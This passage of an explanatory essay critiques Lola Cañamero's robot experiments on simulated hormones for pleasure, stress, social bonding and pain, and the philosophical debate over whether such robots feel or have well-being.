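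The drawback is that thirst has more time to grow while the robot is eating. In this arena, the robot was already shorter of drink than of food for most of its life. Extra pleasure from food made this imbalance slightly worse, while extra pleasure from drink corrected much of it. Thirst caused two of the three deaths with extra pleasure from food and none with extra pleasure from drink, which fits the explanation, although the numbers are tiny.

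### Does the conclusion follow?

Lewis and Cañamero write that pleasure, "including pleasure unrelated to need satisfaction", improved viability. They cite all three experiments for this, but the first two support it only if a fixed α counts as pleasure. They introduce the fixed values as controls to compare with the hormone, but in the conclusion they call the medium value "constant moderate pleasure" and credit it with the best viability in the divided arena.

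That comparison is also the strongest statistical evidence in the study. The paper reports no significance tests, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p of about 0.005 for nine deaths against two. The medium α was very likely safer than the low one. This shows that a robot in this arena should give more weight to what it sees, but it is hard to call that a finding about pleasure, because the weight was fixed.

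The case for hedonic quality therefore depends on the third experiment, where the evidence is weaker. For four deaths against one, the same test gives a p of about 0.3, so a difference at least this large would be common even if the extra pleasure had no effect. If the true death rates were 40% and 10%, Lewis and Cañamero would have needed between 30 and 40 runs per condition for a good chance of detecting the difference. Discomfort fell in all three comparisons, which is more encouraging, but they report no test for those figures either.

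The experiment has another problem that a larger sample would not fix. The extra release nearly tripled the amount of hormone from each pleasurable drink, and no other condition released the same total from a different source. Lewis and Cañamero acknowledge that a stronger response to need satisfaction, for drink alone, could have produced the same total. A robot built that way should have behaved almost identically, even though all its pleasure would have been related to need.

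The condition with extra pleasure from food comes closest to a control for the amount of hormone, because each bite released the same 40 extra units but for the "wrong" resource. It lowered discomfort by 5.4 points, while extra pleasure from drink lowered it by 7.5. Most of the improvement in comfort may therefore come from having more hormone, whichever resource releases it. The robot with equal resources also became more comfortable with extra pleasure, although it had no scarcity to correct. Both results would be expected if the ordinary hormone was too weak, which would also help explain its mediocre performance in the divided arena.

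Lewis and Cañamero argue for a separate source of pleasure partly because it has advantages when food is poor or digestion is slow. They add that it can model more complex kinds of pleasure, such as enjoying a food more after a long absence, or having tastes that differ between cultures. They also cite a 2016 neuroscience study by Tellez and colleagues, which found that separate circuits encode the hedonic and nutritional values of sugar.

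These three advantages are good reasons to build such a robot, but they don't support conclusions drawn from this one. They couldn't have affected its results, because every ball had the same nutritional value, the extra release never varied, and food reduced the deficit at once.

Lewis and Cañamero never tested pleasure without benefit, which is the study's most important gap. Every bite that released the extra hormone also reduced a deficit, so a robot that stayed longer with a pleasurable ball always got more of something it needed. The study shows at most that a signal that doesn't depend on need can be useful when it happens to accompany something useful.

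Berto and colleagues describe the 2016 study as the only similar work they know of. They came closer to testing a conflict between pleasure and need, because their charging stations' pleasure values were unrelated to the energy supplied. Their fast-metabolism agent ignored those values, and they conclude from this that an agent disregards pleasure when its survival is at risk. The Nao had no way to learn to do this, and a pleasurable drink released the same extra hormone however close the robot was to starving.

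In her 2019 retrospective, Cañamero repeats the conclusion that pleasure unrelated to need was useful, and adds that its value depended on the environment and on the robot's "metabolism". The experiments support the claim about the environment, since a high α was best in the easy arena but riskier than a medium one in the divided arena. They give little support to the claim about metabolism. Lewis and Cañamero report only one rate of growth for the deficits, and when they reduced the nutrition in each bite for the third experiment, they also changed the arena and the hormone settings. Berto's simulation did vary metabolism, so it is better evidence that metabolism matters.

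A direct test would add some red balls that release the extra hormone but leave hunger unchanged. After one bite from such a ball, α would be about 0.5. With a food cue of 1 and no drink in view, thirst would then have to exceed hunger by 50%, instead of 10%, to draw the robot away. Relief without benefit can do serious damage in agents that learn. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents an action that reset their needs without advancing their task. They learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without that action. Lewis and Cañamero list resources with different nutritional values and an environment that changes during the run among their next steps.

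## What does the work claim about well-being and feeling in robots?

In Cañamero's papers, a robot's "well-being" means how well it keeps its homeostatic variables within their limits. Lewis and Cañamero take the idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called a system "viable" as long as it stayed within such limits. *The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents* (Khan and Cañamero, 2022), a later study of simulated agents, uses "viability" and "wellbeing" interchangeably. A robot with low deficits therefore has high well-being by definition, unlike a person, who can be well fed and still miserable.

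An observer cannot judge this kind of well-being from a robot's behaviour. The two idealised robots in the scarce-drink arena look the same from outside, but Lewis and Cañamero describe the difference in their well-being as significant because one operates closer to its fatal limit.

Khan and Cañamero measure how long an agent survives, how well it satisfies its needs while alive ("comfort"), and how evenly it satisfies them ("physiological balance"). Each measure can be misleading on its own. An agent with both needs only 10% satisfied has perfect balance, and an agent that does well at first but dies early can have a high comfort score, because comfort is averaged only over the time it was alive.

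### Function and feeling

It is easy to run together three claims about pleasure:

- Pleasure does something useful for an animal, such as keeping it at an activity that is going well.
- A robot can have a mechanism that does the same job.
- A robot with that mechanism feels pleasure.

In her 2019 paper, Cañamero writes that "pleasure (or its functional robot equivalent)" can indicate to a robot whether a stimulus, an action or an interaction is good or bad for it. In the simplest model, she describes pleasure as a "signal", by which she means a modulating parameter. The paper takes no position on whether a robot could be conscious.

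Cañamero allows that robots can have emotions in a limited sense. Frijda listed four functions of emotion: to signal that an event matters to the system's concerns, to detect difficulties in dealing with it, to reset goals and resources in response, and to do all this for every concern in parallel. She writes that a system that performs some of these functions can be said to "(partially) have emotions from a functional point of view". The prey robot would partly qualify, because its hormone signals a threat and makes reaching the nest more urgent.

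Cañamero quotes at length the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, who sets a stricter standard. He argues that a robot does not have emotions just because it behaves as if it did. Researchers would need criteria drawn from a theory of what emotions and feelings are, and the robot would have to resemble humans in relevant ways, both in its internal makeup and in how it is situated in the world. He adds that robotics can teach us something new about emotion only if engineers build an internal architecture that does more than fool people.

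Cañamero says her robots meet this last recommendation because they have an internal "physiology" as well as a body. Adolphs's condition concerns when it would be correct to attribute emotions and feelings to robots, but Cañamero draws the more modest conclusion that robots built along these lines can be "relevant models of emotions".

She also warns against circular definitions. If researchers define emotion as X, Y and Z, and then accept only things that show X, Y and Z, they have settled the question in advance. To avoid this, she recommends comparing criteria across disciplines. Her warning applies both to people who rule out robots by making neurons part of the definition and to people who define emotion by Frijda's functions and conclude that a robot performing them has emotions. Cañamero limits her own claim with the qualifiers "partially" and "from a functional point of view", which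 leave open whether the robot feels anything.

Cañamero uses Simon's contrast between simulating a system and being an instance of it to explain why robots can teach researchers about poorly understood systems. She doesn't extend it to argue that a robot with an artificial pleasure system might have pleasure, just as an artificial satellite is a moon. The analogy would be weak support for that claim. A satellite counts as a moon because it orbits as a moon does, but nobody knows whether regulating a variable and modulating a signal are all that pleasure requires.

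The Nao's needs were also simulated, though its walking and looking were real. The plastic balls supplied no energy, and Lewis and Cañamero recharged the actual battery between runs. The robot "died" when a number in the program reached 100, and the machine could then start another run.

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) go further in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*. They propose a robot that would develop morality from its own bodily needs and from watching how people react to one another. They argue that their design lays the foundation for robots that "can feel guilt, shame and pride". Such robots would come closer to equal moral standing with humans, and people might treat them as moral patients, beings that matter morally for their own sake.

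However, Balkenius and colleagues describe these feelings in functional terms. Shame is the expectation of a social punishment such as scorn, and pride is the expectation of a social reward such as praise. After an event, the program computes how good or bad the robot's new emotional state is by subtracting the expected value from the actual value. A robot that expects praise worth 0.8 and receives praise worth 0.3 ends up at −0.5, a social form of frustration. A program could do this subtraction without feeling anything, and Balkenius and colleagues give no argument that feeling would come with it. Their paper is a design for future robots, and they do not claim that any existing robot is a moral patient.

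### Stress and compulsion

Cañamero's group studies harm in the same way as pleasure. They choose a function, build it into a simulated hormone, and see how it affects the robot's viability. Lewis and Cañamero (2019), in *A Robot Model of Stress-Induced Compulsive Behavior*, applied this method to the compulsions in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Their small wheeled robot had to maintain its energy, its physical integrity and its "integument", a stand-in for fur or feathers. Each variable ran from 0 to 1,000. The robot ate on light patches of floor and groomed at plastic posts to restore its integument. It died if its energy or integrity reached zero, but it could survive without any integument.

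A stress hormone rose when the robot had unmet needs or was hemmed in, and it changed what the robot accepted as good enough. The robot aimed to keep each variable within a target range, and stress narrowed that range. For stress levels up to 1,000, the bottom of the range was:

lowest acceptable value = t − 250 + stress/4

Here t is the middle of the range of acceptable values. Lewis and Cañamero set it at 1,150 for integument, which could not exceed 1,000. With no stress, the lowest acceptable value is 900, which the robot could reach. Above a stress level of 400, the lowest acceptable value exceeds 1,000, so even a perfectly groomed robot perceives a deficit. The robot then releases more stress hormone, which keeps the target out of reach. Lewis and Cañamero suggest that this feedback loop may sustain the compulsion.

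The researchers started each run with the robot's stress at 500. In five of the six conditions, they then trapped the robot under a plastic container while it was feeding, until its stress passed 1,200. In four of those five, they later moved it away from the grooming post at set moments. This imitated exposure and response prevention, a therapy in which patients face a trigger without carrying out their ritual. Each condition had one run of up to 20 minutes.

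| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Never trapped | Survived, with stress fairly stable until late in the run |
| Trapped, then left alone | Groomed too much and ran out of energy after 17 minutes 27 seconds |
| Moved when integument reached 1,000 | Stress fell, and after 850 seconds the robot stopped grooming unaided |
| Moved when energy fell below 300 | Survived, but stress stayed high |
| Moved whenever it started grooming | Survived, but stress rose to 1,804 |
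| Moved when integument passed 800 | Stress fell more slowly, to below 500, and needs stayed better balanced |

When the robot was prevented from grooming at all, it stayed alive and well fed but had the highest stress, so survival alone would be a poor measure of whether an intervention had helped. Lewis and Cañamero call the results preliminary, and with one run per condition, some of the differences could be due to chance. They also note that patients consciously resist their rituals, while the robot "does not have the cognitive capability" to do so.

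### Social support

Khan and Cañamero studied "social buffering", the hypothesis that support from companions reduces the harm done by stress. They simulated six agents of different social ranks, three of which shared social bonds. Each agent needed energy and social contact. When an agent's needs went unmet, or it perceived little food or company, its simulated cortisol rose. The cortisol fell when food and company were plentiful.

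An agent whose cortisol was below its stress tolerance groomed others. Above that tolerance, it groomed only agents it valued at 1 or more and attacked the rest. The program calculated this value by multiplying the strength of any bond by the agent's oxytocin, a simulated hormone released by grooming, and adding the difference in rank. For example, if the bond strength is 1 and rank adds 0.25, a stressed agent with oxytocin at 0.8 values its partner at 1.05 and grooms it, but with oxytocin at 0.5 it values the partner at 0.75 and attacks.

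In one version of the model, this effect on the value of partners was oxytocin's only role. In the other, oxytocin also changed the agent's stress tolerance, which was otherwise fixed at 0.5:

tolerance = 0.5 × (0.5 + oxytocin)

Khan and Cañamero ran 20 simulations per condition, in worlds where the food supply was constant, changed gradually or changed suddenly. They predicted that oxytocin's effect on partners' value would matter more than its effect on tolerance. But the effect on value alone did not significantly improve bonded agents' comfort compared with a model without oxytocin's effects. Adding the effect on tolerance raised their comfort in the harshest world from 0.58–0.61 to 0.73–0.80. With both effects, bonded agents that groomed each other more in the early stages also tended to live longer.

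Khan and Cañamero's explanation is that grooming while food is plentiful raises oxytocin, and therefore tolerance, so the agents keep grooming instead of fighting when food runs short. But in their formula, tolerance rises above the usual 0.5 only when oxytocin is above 0.5. Bonded agents' average tolerance was below 0.5 in six of the nine combinations of world and bonded group, so in those six they tolerated less stress on average than agents without the effect.

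The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Average oxytocin levels of 0.40 to 0.74 imply tolerances of at least 0.45, but the reported average tolerances go as low as 0.33. The simulations give good evidence that the second version worked better, but it is less clear why.

### Pain that improves well-being

Pain can persist in chronic conditions and stress can change it, so it is not a direct readout of damage. In *The effects of stress and predation on pain perception in robots*, L'Haridon and Cañamero (2023) tested a robot that had to find resources under different levels and timings of predation. Simulated cortisol altered the robot's perception of pain. This helped the robot when the danger from predators was high, but was less adaptive when the danger was low.

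The result fits the earlier prey robot, whose hormone made it register damage before any had occurred. It also shows that "well-being" in these papers is far from its everyday meaning. More pain usually makes a person's life worse, but a robot that is more sensitive to "pain" can have higher well-being in a dangerous arena because it keeps its variables in a safer range.

Cañamero's publication page on the French archive HAL shows that she continued with these themes in a 2022 workshop poster, *Wellbeing and the adaptive value of pain*, and a 2023 book chapter, *When Emotional Machines Are Intelligent Machines*. A 2024 conference paper is about people's sense of control during physical interaction with a robot.

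### The case against robot pain

Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argues in *Could a robot feel pain?* (2024) that current and near-future robots cannot feel pain. Sharkey starts by distinguishing pain, a subjective experience, from nociception, a reflex response to something harmful. Engineers have given robots versions of this reflex. In one experiment, a Nao robot learned to avoid a black object that had hit its arm, but Sharkey does not count this as pain.

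To judge whether an animal feels pain, researchers look for a combination of a nervous system that can process pain, behaviour such as guarding a wound, and signs that painkillers help. In experiments by Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon, trout injected with bee venom or vinegar behaved as though in distress, and morphine stopped the behaviour. Sharkey argues that robots meet few of these criteria.

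Sharkey's deeper objection is that robots are neither living nor homeostatic. A living body maintains its own organisation and its cells depend on one another, while a robot relies on parts made elsewhere, which engineers can add or remove. She also concludes that without a nervous system there is no conscious self to feel pain.

Cañamero's robots are homeostatic in the sense that they regulate internal variables. Sharkey doesn't discuss them, but her objection still counts against them. The Nao's simulated energy did nothing to keep the machine running, so the robot was not maintaining itself by "eating".

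The prey robot also shows why behaviour is weaker evidence in robots than in animals. It gives up food to go to a safe nest, which resembles the trade-offs researchers look for in animals. A programmer could also give it a "painkiller" by setting the hormone's effect to zero. But Avila-García and Cañamero added the hormone to make the robot react before it was hit, which explains its behaviour without reference to feeling. Sharkey cites a similar point by Jilles Smids, that when a robot dog acts as if it is in pain after someone hits it, the most likely explanation is that its designers made it do so.

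### The functionalist reply

A functionalist would say that pain depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. If pain is a state that registers damage, changes priorities and guides behaviour, then neurons are only one way to produce it. Cañamero makes the related point that Frijda's functions of emotion apply across structurally different bodies. The philosopher Michael Tye imagines a robot rabbit whose internal states make it respond to painful stimuli just as a living rabbit would, and argues that we should assume it is conscious. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building vulnerable robots that have to preserve themselves, hoping they could develop an equivalent of feelings.

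This is a good reply to the objection that robots have no neurons, because Sharkey doesn't show that neurons are necessary. It is much weaker support for the claim that Cañamero's robots feel anything. As Sharkey notes, pain in humans also depends on attention, expectation and emotion, whereas the prey robot's hormone only adds a number to a deficit. A functionalist could therefore accept that Tye's rabbit is conscious and still deny that the prey robot is in pain.

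The philosopher John Danaher argues, by contrast, that if a robot behaves roughly like an animal that has moral status, we should give the robot that status too, whatever is going on inside it. This fits poorly with Cañamero's idea of well-being, because her two robots in the scarce-drink arena behave identically, yet one is much closer to death. If that difference matters morally, which her papers don't argue, then behaviour alone can't determine a robot's moral status.

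Sharkey also worries that people who wrongly believe a robot can suffer might spend time and energy caring for it, or trust it to look after children or older people. Some of Cañamero's robots do invite care. At the London Science Museum, her group showed visitors robots that explored a play mat. A "needy" robot barked, flashed its lights and looked for faces when its arousal rose, while an "independent" one did little to attract attention. Cañamero sees an advantage in giving robots their own needs, because people more readily treat such robots as agents. In the museum robots, though, arousal was an internal parameter, and the designers chose how strongly each robot would express it.
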